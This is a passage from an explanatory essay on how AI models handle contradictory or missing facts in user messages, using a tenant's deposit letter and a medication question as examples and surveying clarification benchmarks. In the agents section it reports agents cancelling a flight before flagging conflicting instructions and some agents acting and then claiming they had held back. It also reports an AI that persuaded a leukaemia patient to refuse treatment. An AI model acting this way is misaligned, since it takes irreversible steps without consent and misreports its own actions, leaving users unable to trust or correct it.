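The rates in the two studies aren't directly comparable, because Manoranjan and colleagues had patients object three times to diagnoses, many of them difficult, while Ping and colleagues used a single challenge on questions with a known answer. The rates in Ping and colleagues' study also varied by model, from 0.4 percent for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.1 percent for a version of DeepSeek-R1.

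Neither study involved users who had contradicted themselves. The users were wrong about medicine, where a model can have better information than they do. But the ibuprofen user knows much more than the model about which tablets they took this morning. A model that learned only to resist pressure might reject a genuine correction, so a model should consider what the user's reply adds. The replies in this table are invented.

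| Reply to the flag | What it adds | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| "I stopped taking it in January." | A fact that explains both statements | Accept it and continue with the remaining safety questions |
| "My doctor knows I take apixaban and told me three days of ibuprofen is fine." | A relevant fact, though the model can't check it | Tell them to follow the doctor's instructions and list the signs of bleeding |
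| "I already told you, I don't take anything." | A firmer denial, but no explanation of the blood thinner | Keep the warning and ask once what "my blood thinner" referred to |
| "Apixaban isn't a blood thinner." | A false claim about medicine | Correct it and keep the warning |
| "I'm a nurse, and it's fine." | Nothing about what the user takes | Keep the advice and explain it in more technical terms |

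A firm denial is the hardest case. The user has now seen both statements and chosen one, so the denial should count for more than the original remark. But by the earlier calculation, a denial that is right 90 percent of the time still leaves too much risk for a plain "yes". If the follow-up question doesn't help, the model should stop asking and can write, "I'll take your word that you don't take one. If there is any chance that you do, don't take ibuprofen until a pharmacist has checked."

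Giving in can have serious consequences. Manoranjan and colleagues describe Joe Riley, a man with leukaemia whose AI model had convinced him that he had a rare complication and that his doctor's treatment would make it worse. He refused treatment even after two other doctors contradicted the model, and by the time he relented it was too late to save him.

### Suspecting a falsehood

Suppose the model points out the contradiction and the tenant replies, "Just put 3 March. That makes the landlord late." The tenant may be impatient but telling the truth, or may be choosing the date because it helps their case. Further questions would mostly get the same answer. Police officers can persist when they are suspicious because they can look for other evidence, which the model can't do.

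The model doesn't have enough evidence to accuse the tenant of lying, but it can reply, "I'll use 3 March if that's when you moved out. The landlord may have a record of the inspection on 10 March, so it's worth checking the date against an email or a receipt for the keys before you send this. If you aren't sure, I can ask for the deposit without giving a date." This gives useful advice to a tenant who misremembered and warns a dishonest one that the false date could backfire.

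The model also shouldn't vouch for what it can't check. The letter can contain "I moved out on 3 March", because that is the tenant's claim and the tenant will sign it. If the tenant asks whether they would win in court, the model should make its answer conditional: "If you can show that you left on 3 March, the landlord is probably late."

But if the tenant writes, "I really left on the 11th, but put the 3rd," they have admitted the date is false, and the model should refuse to use it, though it can still offer to write an accurate letter. The model should also be more cautious when a false statement could seriously harm somebody else. If a user gives two different weights for a child and asks how much medicine to give, the model shouldn't calculate a dose from whichever weight the user insists on. It should ask them to weigh the child or check the dose with a pharmacist.

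## Going on under a stated interpretation

A model can sometimes state an assumption and go on without waiting for the user to settle a contradiction. This works best when the user will see the assumption before acting on the response. It may also be the most helpful option left when the user can't find out which version is true or is tired of questions.

### Four versions of the deposit letter

Suppose the landlord has 21 days after the tenant leaves to return the deposit, and the tenant asks for the letter on 28 March. If the tenant left on 3 March, the deadline passed on 24 March. If the tenant was still living there on 10 March, the deadline is 31 March at the earliest. The first of the invented versions below tells the tenant the most about the conflict.

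| Form | What the model writes | What the tenant can correct, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Stated assumption | Above the letter: "You wrote that you left on 3 March, but also that you still lived there on 10 March. I've used 3 March, which makes the landlord late. If that's wrong, the letter needs to change." | The date and the claim of lateness, before sending, if they read the note |
| Conditional answer | "If you left on 3 March, write, 'The deadline was 24 March.' If you left on 10 March or later, write, 'Please return my deposit within 21 days of the day I left.'" | They choose the right sentence before sending |
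| Draft with a blank | "I moved out on [date you left for good]. Please return my deposit of £900." | The date, which they have to fill in before sending |
| Silent resolution | "I moved out on 3 March. You should have returned my deposit by 24 March." | Both claims, but only if they spot the problem before the landlord does |

The note above the letter discloses the most, but it isn't always the safest option, because the tenant can easily skip it or copy only the letter. A blank is hard to miss but doesn't explain the conflict, and the tenant may still fill it with the same mistaken date. It works best with a sentence explaining the problem.

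When a model leaves a disputed fact blank, it also has to leave out any claim that depends on that fact. If the letter leaves the moving date blank but still calls the landlord late, the model is still assuming a date.

Conditional answers quickly become unwieldy. One disputed fact with two possible values requires two versions of the answer, but three such facts can require eight. The model can then leave blanks for the disputed facts, or state an assumption about the less important ones.

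### When silence is acceptable

A model can reasonably say nothing about a conflict if every interpretation leads to the same answer. Suppose the tenant writes that the inspection took ten minutes and later that it took twenty. The letter doesn't mention the length of the inspection, and pointing out the conflict would only make the tenant wonder whether it matters. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, where they say an assistant should commit to a final answer only when one interpretation is clearly the most likely or the remaining uncertainty is irrelevant.

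The model may wrongly judge a conflict to be harmless. It can compare drafts, as suggested earlier, and should be ready to return to the conflict if it becomes important. For example, the length of the inspection would matter if the tenant later complained that the landlord had rushed it.

Listing every assumption would avoid that judgment, but the user could miss an important one. If a model lists ten assumptions in no particular order and a tenant reads only the first three, the tenant has only a 30 percent chance of seeing the one about the moving date. The model should instead put the one or two assumptions that could change the answer at the top and omit the rest. If the tenant must not miss an item, leaving it blank for them to fill in is safer than adding a note about it.

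### Choosing an interpretation

A model that always chooses the most probable interpretation ignores how serious a mistake would be. In the earlier ibuprofen calculation, there was an 80 percent chance that the user no longer took a blood thinner. Such a model would therefore answer "yes", although the expected loss from "yes" was five times the loss from "no".

Another rule is to follow the latest statement. It works for explicit corrections and changes of mind, but it fails when the later remark is a slip. Suppose the tenant has written three times that the deposit was £900, and then asks, "Can you add that he's had my £90 since I moved in?" A model that follows the latest figure would draft a request for a tenth of the money. The tenant mentioned the new figure in passing and gave no sign of correcting the old one, so there is good reason to keep £900 and mention the discrepancy.

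Models can even act on a change that the user has explicitly rejected. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight models and 414 tasks. In one task, a user is buying four bags, suggests two instead, and then decides to keep four, so the total should stay at $300.

When the user proposed and then rejected a change partway through a conversation, average accuracy was 8.1 percentage points lower than in the same conversation without the proposal. An accepted change lowered it by 5.6 points and a neutral clarification by 4.4, so extra conversation probably explains part of the loss. But in a wider group of ten models, 60 percent of the new errors after a rejection contained the rejected proposal. The problem also appeared when the whole exchange was in a single message. A model therefore needs to track which statements still apply as well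 as which came last.

The charitable rule is to look for an interpretation that makes both statements true. Perhaps the tenant moved the furniture out on 3 March and slept in the flat until the 11th. The model can usefully mention that possibility when it points out the contradiction. But if it writes "I moved out in stages" in the letter, it puts an invented event into a document that the tenant will sign. In the ibuprofen example, the charitable interpretation is that the user has stopped taking the blood thinner, which also makes ibuprofen look safe.

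The safest rule is to choose the interpretation that does least harm if it is wrong. This rule works for the ibuprofen example, but sometimes no interpretation is safe. Suppose somebody with type 1 diabetes writes that they have taken their evening insulin, and later that they haven't. A second dose could make their blood sugar dangerously low, and a missed dose could let it rise dangerously high, so the model shouldn't assume either account is correct. It should tell them to check their blood sugar and call their diabetes team or an urgent medical line before injecting.

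A sensible first step is to look for an answer that works under every interpretation, such as a letter that asks for the deposit without giving a date. If there isn't one, the model should follow any clear correction the user has made, and otherwise weigh how likely each interpretation is against the harm a mistake would cause. A charitable view of the user is most useful when the model is deciding how to word its message.

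### Early assumptions in long conversations

Stating an assumption helps only if the model drops it when the user corrects it. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) tested how well models cope when facts arrive gradually, by splitting complete instructions into "shards" that each contain one piece of information.

One instruction asks how long Jay needs to reach 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the sharded version, the user first asks only, "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and gives the production rate, the target and the melting in later messages. A model that knows the rate and the target but not the melting could reasonably answer three hours. But 8 snowballs melt each hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours.

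The researchers tested 15 models on 600 instructions covering programming, database queries, tool use, arithmetic, table captions and summaries. A simulated user revealed at most one shard of an instruction per turn. For comparison, the models also received each original instruction in one message and, separately, a list of all its shards. The researchers ran each version ten times per model.

When the shards arrived one at a time, scores fell by an average of 39 percent. The rewording caused little of that drop, since models given the shards as a list scored 95 percent as high as they did with the original instruction. In a smaller test of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, even splitting an instruction into two messages caused a large drop.

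To see whether the models had become less able or less consistent, the researchers used two measures. If *S* is the set of scores from repeated runs of one instruction, then

aptitude = 90th percentile of *S*

unreliability = 90th percentile of *S* − 10th percentile of *S*.

Aptitude fell by 16 percent, while unreliability rose by 112 percent. For the same sharded instruction, a model's good and bad runs differed by about 50 points on average. The models could often still solve the problem, but whether they did depended largely on how the conversation went.

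Laban and Hayashi found that models tended to attempt a full answer too early, guessing the missing details and then building on those guesses. On programming and arithmetic, scores averaged 31 points when the first full answer came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64 when it came in the last fifth. This is only a correlation, but it is a good reason to label an early draft as provisional.

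These conversations contained gaps but no deliberate contradictions, and the simulated user always supplied every fact in the end. Real users may leave some out, so the researchers think their results underestimate the problem.

Newer models have improved, but unevenly. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average accuracy loss of 33 percent, though some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python programming. The next table shows Chen and colleagues' results on four of the same task types, averaged over GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

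| Task | Everything in one message | Spread over several turns | Spread over turns, with a rejected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 98% | 94% | 88% |
| Arithmetic | 96% | 68% | 62% |
| Tool use | 94% | 42% | 41% |
| Database queries | 95% | 41% | 36% |

The programming results show that a large loss isn't inevitable. Access to documents may also limit the loss. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), ten models answered questions using a search system. Spreading a question over several turns raised unreliability by 5.1 to 7.8 points but left the best results largely intact.

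Medical conversations show a decline too. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. Some of that drop may be because follow-up questions are harder, not because of the conversation itself.

### Rebuilding an answer after a correction

A model can accept a correction and still leave traces of the old interpretation in its answer. Lin and colleagues give the example of a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes this means a board meeting, and the user then explains it is an engineering review of a failed launch. The assistant adds the causes of the failure, but the memo still reads like a presentation to the board.

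The same could happen with the deposit letter. If the tenant corrects the moving date to 11 March and the model changes only the date, the letter will still wrongly call the landlord late. The model should rewrite the letter from the corrected facts.

In a small test, Lin and colleagues told models to discard their earlier assumptions and start again after a clarification. The success rate rose from 17.5 to 27.5 percent, and the measured traces of the old interpretation disappeared. In another small test, on ways of handling the original ambiguity, models committed to a wrong interpretation in 40 percent of cases when they answered directly, 27 percent when they listed their assumptions, and none when they asked first. Only models that settled the uncertainty and then wrote a fresh answer left no such traces. Both tests used Gemini 2.5 models, so newer models may behave differently.

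### How strongly models react to new facts

A model also has to decide how much each new fact should change its conclusion. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compared seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, against Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability as evidence arrives.

The simplest task was to estimate the bias of a coin from a series of flips. If every possible bias is equally likely at the start, the probability of heads on the next flip after *h* heads in *n* flips should be

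(*h* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

After eight heads in ten flips, that gives 9/12, or 75 percent. Models usually moved in the right direction, but smaller ones often stayed too close to 50 percent and larger ones often became too confident.

In a medical task, a simulated patient revealed symptoms one message at a time, and models rated the urgency on a four-level scale. Even when the patient reported everything accurately, models moved many of the middle cases towards the extremes. Depending on the model, they misclassified 54 to 95 percent of "urgent" cases, mostly as emergencies. Larger models tended to rate cases that needed observation as routine. An overconfident model may state a single assumption when a conditional answer would be better.

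The study also used 100 Reddit posts in which someone asks whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Models rated the poster less likely to be at fault when they talked with a simulated poster than when they read the same facts without a conversation. The bias was strongest early in the conversation. In larger models it shrank as more facts emerged, but it didn't disappear.

A model helping the tenant may also accept the tenant's side too readily, which is another reason not to rely on the charitable rule. The models tested were older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, so the bias could be much larger or smaller in current ones.

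### Keeping a list of facts

A model could guard against these mistakes by keeping a list that records whether each fact is confirmed, disputed or unknown. For the tenant, it might look like this:

| Status | Fact | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The deposit was £900 | The tenancy agreement, which the tenant pasted in |
| Disputed | The tenant left on 3 March, or on 10 March or later | Two messages from the tenant |
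| Disputed | The landlord is late | Depends on the moving date |
| Unknown | Whether the landlord has claimed any deductions | The tenant hasn't mentioned any |

The evidence for such lists is mixed. Repeating the facts seems to help. In Laban and Hayashi's study, GPT-4o scored 59.1 on four tasks with sharded instructions and 76.6 when a final message repeated all the shards. In a real conversation, a model can't know which message will be the last, so they also tried repeating all earlier information at every turn. That gave 65.3, still far below the 93.0 for the original instructions.

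But a list can also make a guess look like a fact. Lin and colleagues had models keep a ledger with a single current interpretation. The score for traces of the old interpretation was 0.295, compared with 0.177 when models worked from the ordinary conversation. With summaries, the score was 0.228, though the success rate also rose from 43.2 to 48.7 percent. In a separate analysis, 62.5 percent of summaries made an unresolved ambiguity look settled.

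A list with a "disputed" category would probably avoid the ledger's main weakness, but neither experiment tested one. Like a summary, the list should keep the user's exact words beside any disputed item.

### When a model acts through tools

AI agents can act on an assumption, such as by sending an email or cancelling a booking. Stating the assumption is much less useful if the user only learns of it afterwards. If an agent tells a tenant, "I assumed you left on 3 March and have emailed the landlord", the tenant had no chance to correct the date before the email was sent.

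Tools can also encourage guessing because they need specific values, called arguments, such as a location for a weather service. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Ask*, had ten volunteers write 1,000 requests for tools to handle. Of the faulty requests, 56 percent lacked essential information and 17 percent contained errors. The researchers then built a test, Noisy-ToolBench, in which agents often invented missing arguments.

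With an ordinary step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o asked the expected question in 52 percent of cases with missing information, and o3-mini in none. An instruction to check for missing or incorrect details before using a tool raised those figures to 90 and 78 percent. Correct tool calls rose from 48 to 58 percent of cases for GPT-4o and from 16 to 54 percent for o3-mini. But GPT-4o also asked an average of 0.62 irrelevant or repeated questions per task.

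More recent models still have trouble holding back. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair. The other task has a single change, such as a file marked 2024 that an official register lists as 2025, which means the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. A model gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

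Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 59.5 percent, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4. All the models together averaged 51 percent for missing arguments, 33 percent for conflicting requirements and 28 percent for conflicting evidence. In the earlier test with recommendation requests, models instead had more trouble with gaps than with contradictions. The results may differ because an empty field in a tool makes a gap obvious, whereas either of two conflicting values can fill it.

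Models weren't more careful when their actions would change something. They held back correctly in 58.5 percent of those cases and in 61.8 percent of cases that required only information. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 2.6 percent of the cases that called for restraint, the agent took the action and then claimed to have held back.

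The scoring may be too strict for tasks that only require a report. An agent that writes the report and clearly states its assumption may fail the test, even though the user could easily correct the assumption. The strict standard makes sense for actions that can't be undone.

An agent should therefore do the reversible work first. It can find a suitable new flight before cancelling the old one. For the tenant, it can look up the deadline and save the letter as a draft. Before sending it, the agent should ask, "What date did you leave for good? I'll send the letter once you've confirmed the date."

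## Testing how a model responds

A good test needs pairs of nearly identical accounts, where only one account in each pair calls for a question or a flag. Such pairs expose a model that catches every gap by asking about every account, as well as one that avoids needless questions by never asking.

### Building the test

The procedure below borrows from several published tests and uses the tenant's letter as its example.

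1. Start with a complete account, from which an expert can write the correct letter without asking anything.
2. Find the decisive facts. The expert changes one fact at a time and notes whether the letter would have to change. A different moving date changes the deadline, but a longer inspection changes nothing.
3. Remove a decisive fact to create a gap, or add a statement that conflicts with it to create a contradiction.
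4. Keep the intact account as a control, and make the same kinds of change to facts that don't matter.
5. Have at least two experts list the acceptable responses to each version before they see any model's replies.
6. Run each version several times, because a model can respond differently to the same message.

| Version | What the tenant's account contains | Acceptable responses |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | One clear moving date | Write the letter |
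| Decisive gap | No moving date | Ask for it, leave a marked blank, or write a letter that doesn't need it |
| Decisive contradiction | "I moved out on 3 March" and "still living there on 10 March" | Flag both statements and ask, leave a blank, or state an assumption above the letter |
| Harmless gap | No mention of how long the inspection took | Write the letter |
| Harmless contradiction | An inspection of ten minutes, later twenty | Write the letter |
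| Explicit correction | "Sorry, I left on the 11th, not the 3rd" | Use 11 March |
| Answer elsewhere | No date in the message, but one in an email the tenant pasted in | Use the date in the email |

The last version matters because a model shouldn't ask for information it already has. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate mobile phones, also distinguishes between details an agent can infer from the user's history and details only the user can supply.

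Deleting text is the cleanest way to make an account incomplete. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test built on programming problems, annotators only delete text, and the deleted words become the answer to the clarifying question. Creating a contradiction requires adding a statement, so the intact account should also get a sentence of similar length that contradicts nothing. Otherwise the two versions differ in length as well as consistency.

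The next step is to check that the change affects the result. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) made three to five details missing, ambiguous or contradictory in each of 300 programming and database tasks. They kept a task only if their reference models almost always failed it without asking (a pass rate of 5 percent or less) and at least one model passed close to 90 percent of the time once it had all the details. The first check removes tasks that a model can solve by guessing, and the second removes tasks that are too hard even with all the details.

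A contradiction between two dates would fail the first check, since a silent guess is often right. The test can address this by changing which date is true while keeping the messages the same. If the simulated tenant left on 3 March in half the runs and on 11 March in the other half, a model that always silently picks the same date will be right only half the time.

Experts should also accept different responses when the user's situation calls for them. In one conversation from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, the user demands the cause of a headache and refuses to give any more information, so a clarifying question would be pointless. The criteria reward a suitably uncertain or conditional answer and a recommendation to get professional advice.

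### What to measure

Each kind of response needs its own measures, because a model can ask good questions and still write poor flags.

| Response | What to measure | A reply that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | How often the model asks on altered and intact accounts, how many decisive facts its questions cover, and how many turns it uses | "Can you tell me more about the flat?" |
| Flag | Whether it names the right pair of statements, and how often it flags a consistent account | "Some of your dates look wrong." |
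| Stated assumption | Whether the user will see it, whether experts find it defensible, and whether the rest of the reply follows it | A note that assumes 11 March, above a letter that calls the landlord late on 28 March |
| Any response | Whether the final result is correct | A letter with the wrong deadline |

For questions, Trinh and colleagues combine two measures. Precision is the share of the model's questions that concern a real problem, and recall is the share of the problems that its questions resolve. Their score, Ask-F1, is

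2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a task has five problems and a model asks 50 questions to resolve four of them, its recall is 80 percent but its precision is 8 percent, which gives a score of 14.5 percent.

A test should distinguish essential questions from those that are only useful. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) separates the two before scoring begins. It also marks a model down for asking an essential question too late to inform the decision, and gives credit for a good question even if the patient can't answer it. The last rule is fair because a test of the model shouldn't penalize it for what the patient can't remember.

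Experts can judge whether an assumption is defensible, but ordinary readers are better judges of whether it is visible, because experts know where to look. Evaluators can show ordinary readers the reply for a minute and then ask which moving date the letter relies on. Evaluators can also test whether the model follows its own assumption by having the simulated tenant correct the date in the next message. Every claim that depends on the date should then change.

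Final results need to compare three conditions: the intact account, the altered account with no chance to ask questions, and the altered account with that chance. If a model is right 90, 50 and 70 percent of the time respectively, asking questions recovered half of the accuracy lost to the alteration.

### How the base rate changes the picture

When few accounts are contradictory, most of a model's flags can be wrong even if it rarely flags consistent accounts. Suppose a model flags 60 percent of contradictory accounts and 5 percent of consistent ones. If 50 accounts in 1,000 are contradictory, the model correctly flags 30 of them and wrongly flags about 48 of the other 950, so only about 39 percent of its flags are correct.

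If *b* is the share of accounts that are contradictory, *d* the share of those that the model flags, and *f* the share of consistent accounts that it flags, the share of flags that are right is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The table shows what happens when one of these numbers changes.

| Situation | Correct flags per 1,000 accounts | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 30 | 48 | 39% |
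| The model flags every contradictory account | 50 | 48 | 51% |
| It flags only 1% of consistent accounts | 30 | 10 | 76% |
| Half of the accounts are contradictory | 300 | 25 | 92% |

A test with equal numbers of contradictory and consistent accounts makes a model look much more trustworthy than it would be in use. Reducing false alarms raises the share of flags that are correct more than catching every contradiction does.

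The 5 percent share is invented, and the real share will differ between, for example, medical questions and recipe requests. Applying it to earlier results still shows how much models can differ. About 86 percent of flags would be correct for the models that Chen and colleagues tested, which rarely raised false alarms. Only 11 percent would be correct for GPT-4o when He and colleagues told it to look for conflicts, because it raised so many false alarms.

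A test also needs many consistent accounts to measure the false-alarm rate well. Five false alarms in 100 such accounts are compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 11 percent. For the model above, the share of correct flags could therefore be anywhere between 22 and 61 percent.

### Tests in which the model can ask

*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) introduces AskBench, which turns questions from existing tests of maths, medicine, science and general reasoning into short conversations. For 400 of the questions, a language model removes important details or makes them vague, and lists them as checkpoints. For another 400, it leaves the question complete but adds false claims that the user states confidently, such as that the diabetes drug metformin works by stimulating the release of insulin.

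A judge model then runs the conversation and classifies each reply from the model being tested as a question or a final answer. If the reply is a question, the judge plays the user and reveals only what the question covers. If it is an answer, the judge compares it with the correct one. The model being tested has three turns and must answer on the last.

| Model | Missing details: correct answers | Missing details: all obtained | False claims: correct answers | False claims: all corrected |
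|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 12% | 84% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 12% | 73% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33% | 21% | 44% | 19% |

At least the two stronger models corrected false claims much more often than they asked for missing details. Missing details lowered scores compared with the original questions, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 93 percent.

Gemini answered 57 percent correctly even though it obtained all the missing details in only 12 percent of cases. It may have guessed well, especially on multiple-choice questions, or some of the missing details may not have been decisive. Zhao and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation. When they checked 50 of these items, the list of missing details was incomplete in five and not objective enough in six, partly because some removed details didn't strictly determine the answer.

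AskBench measures over-asking less well. It counts a question as redundant only if the model asks it after resolving every checkpoint. Gemini's redundant-question rate on missing details was zero, but it seldom resolved every checkpoint. Conversations based on the intact questions would give a much clearer figure.

*ClarifyCodeBench* uses a stricter format. Each of its 419 programming problems lacks one to three details. For example, "the square of A + B" could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. On each turn, the model must either ask one question or write the final code. If the question matches one that the annotators listed, the model receives the missing detail. If not, it gets a standard reply that this point isn't ambiguous, which could mislead a model that has found a real ambiguity the annotators missed.

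Fang and colleagues reward models for asking important questions early. Their first score starts with the sum

Σᵢ *hᵢ* / log₂(*i* + 1),

where *hᵢ* is 1 if question *i* covers a new gap and 0 if it doesn't. A useful first question therefore adds 1, and a useful second question adds 0.63. They divide the sum by the highest possible total for the number of turns the model used, up to the number of gaps.

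Because of that division, a model that asks about one of three gaps and then writes code gets a perfect score. A second score partly corrects for this by comparing the number of rounds with the ideal number. It is 1 when the two match and falls to 0.5 when the model is off by half the ideal number. Neither score is reliable on its own, and a plain count of the remaining gaps would be easier to understand.

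The problems needed about 1.65 questions on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked an average of 0.29 questions per problem without extended reasoning and 0.24 with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22, but many of its questions were not about the missing information. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best scores on both measures, but it solved only 39 percent of the incomplete problems, compared with 50 percent of the complete ones. When a problem was missing two pieces of information, even the best model asked about both only 8 percent of the time.

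HiL-Bench tested somewhat newer models and found a similar weakness. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 91 percent of database tasks when it had all the information, but on 39 percent when it had to ask for some of it. GPT-5.4 fell from 86 to 17 percent, and its questions resolved only 23 percent of the problems.

### Tests of a single reply

HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a user message that the model answers. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's seven themes, one of which is context-seeking. Conversations in that theme test whether a model notices missing clinical details and asks for them. In the other themes, criteria about "context awareness" also cover clarifying questions.

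Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A reply's score is the sum of the points for all the criteria it meets, including negative ones, divided by the total positive points available, with a minimum of zero. If a reply earns 15 of 20 possible points but also meets a criterion worth −5, it scores (15 − 5)/20, or 0.5.

Some criteria reward a model for not asking for more context. In one conversation, a clinician describes a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis whose oxygen level keeps falling. A reply can earn 5 points for staying relevant without seeking unnecessary context, and another 5 for making an emergency referral early and clearly. Criteria like these are a good way to test whether a model recognises that a question can wait.

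HealthBench's main limitation is that the conversation stops after one reply. The benchmark can show whether a model asks a sensible question, but testing whether the model uses the answer would require at least one more turn.

OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. According to the Becker's article *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, it covers consultations, documentation and medical research, and physicians wrote the conversations. It accompanies a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, so it is probably a weaker guide to how models handle gaps in patients' own accounts.

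OpenAI's Model Spec Evals test clarification as a small part of a much wider set of rules. Guo and Wolfe used models to help write 596 prompts for 225 focus areas, and gave each prompt a short description of what counts as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking grades every reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o complied on 72 percent of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89 percent and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87 percent.

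These prompts cover all the Model Spec's policies on text conversations, including the one on assumptions and clarifying questions. The published results don't include a separate score for that policy, and such a score would be very imprecise because there are fewer than three prompts per focus area on average. So the 87 percent figure is almost no help in predicting how GPT-5.4 Thinking would respond to the tenant's dates.

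### Simulated users who help too much

Multi-turn tests usually rely on simulated users, which tend to volunteer information that real people would leave out. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played customers in 165 airline and shop tasks, and 31 models played the same customers. The AI agent being tested succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulated users.

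A simulated customer often gave a full name, email address and order number at once, whereas a person might just ask for help with a return. Short messages made up 29 percent of the people's turns but only 1 percent of GPT-4o's.

Simulated users who reveal information before the agent requests it can distort a test of how well the agent asks questions, with little effect on its success rate. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and changed only the model that played the user. Revealing information early was the most common mistake among the seven simulated users. It lowered the agent's success rate by only about 4 percentage points on average, but the agent asked 0.26 fewer questions in successful conversations. A researcher who saw only the low question rate might fault the agent for not asking about things the user had already told it.

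One solution is to store the answers and release each one only when a question targets it, as HiL-Bench does. Any other question gets the reply "irrelevant question". This prevents leaks, but no real tenant would respond that way. A free-form simulated user is more natural and needs more checking:

- Score the simulated user separately from the model being tested. Jain and Sandhu pass a conversation only if the simulated user follows every rule that applies, including the rule against volunteering facts.
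- Compare its replies with its hidden facts. Won, Kook and Jo (2026), in *Think Like a Doctor*, had three annotators check 265 replies from a simulated patient that described symptoms vaguely. Only 0.75 percent contradicted the patient's profile. This check is essential in a test of contradictions, because an accidental one can turn a control into a contradictory account.
- Repeat the test with different models as the user. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), changing that model moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulated users were also least accurate as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.
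- Have people complete a smaller set of the same conversations, and see whether the models still rank in the same order.

Checks on simulated users can miss faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately gave simulated users ten faults, such as approving broken work or revealing all their requirements at the start. Four existing sets of checks caught between zero and six of them. The researchers' own set caught all ten, but they had designed both the faults and the checks.

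Telling a simulated user to behave more like a person may not work either. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 mini, its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale. The trial was small, and better instructions might succeed.

### Judges that reward any question

A judge model can credit a reply for asking a question, even if the user's answer wouldn't help. For example, a model might silently choose 3 March, write the letter and end with "Would you like a more formal tone?"

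Suppose a model asks the right question for 20 percent of altered accounts and a useless one for another 60 percent. A judge that recognises 95 percent of the right questions but also accepts 15 percent of the useless ones would produce a success rate of 28 percent. That is far above the true rate of 20 percent, even though most of the judge's verdicts would be correct.

Judge models seem to be more reliable at scoring final answers than at scoring questions. When Zhao and colleagues gave 50 AskBench conversations to three judge models, each pair agreed 96 to 98 percent of the time on whether the final answer was correct, but only 60 to 80 percent of the time on the scoring of earlier turns, which depends on what each question covers. The judge in *ClarifyCodeBench* had an easier task, matching a question to a short list, and its agreement with human labels was 0.89 on a scale where 0 is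 chance and 1 is perfect.

Medical criteria are harder to grade. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared the grades that GPT-4.1 and physicians gave to a sample of HealthBench replies. The model scored 0.707 out of 1 on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising met and unmet criteria. Some of the shortfall may come from disagreement among the physicians.

The best check is to test the judge before using it. Guo and Wolfe wrote hypothetical replies, had people label them as compliant or not, and looked for disagreements with the grader's verdict. A similar set for the tenant's contradiction could include these replies:

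| Reply | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| "What date did you leave for good?" | Good question |
| "Please tell me the date you left for good." | Good question, even without a question mark |
| "Can you provide more details?" | Too vague |
| "How long did the inspection take?" | Irrelevant |
| "You left on 3 March, right?" | Leading, and doesn't mention the conflict |
| "I've used 3 March. Shall I make it more polite?" | Discloses a date but not the conflict, and the question is irrelevant |

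The scoring criteria need checking too. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, found criteria that contradicted each other because different physicians had written them. In a case about leg cramps, one criterion gave 9 points for advising the user to seek care if the cramps persisted, and another deducted 9 for failing to do so. A reply without that advice is therefore marked down twice for the same omission. A test of whether models flag contradictions could easily repeat this mistake by rewarding a model for naming both conflicting dates and penalising it for leaving one out.

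### Contradictions that are too easy to spot

Test writers often put conflicting statements close together and state both plainly. HiL-Bench, for example, includes a request for statistics about schools in northern California that names schools in the south. A model can detect this conflict without starting the task.

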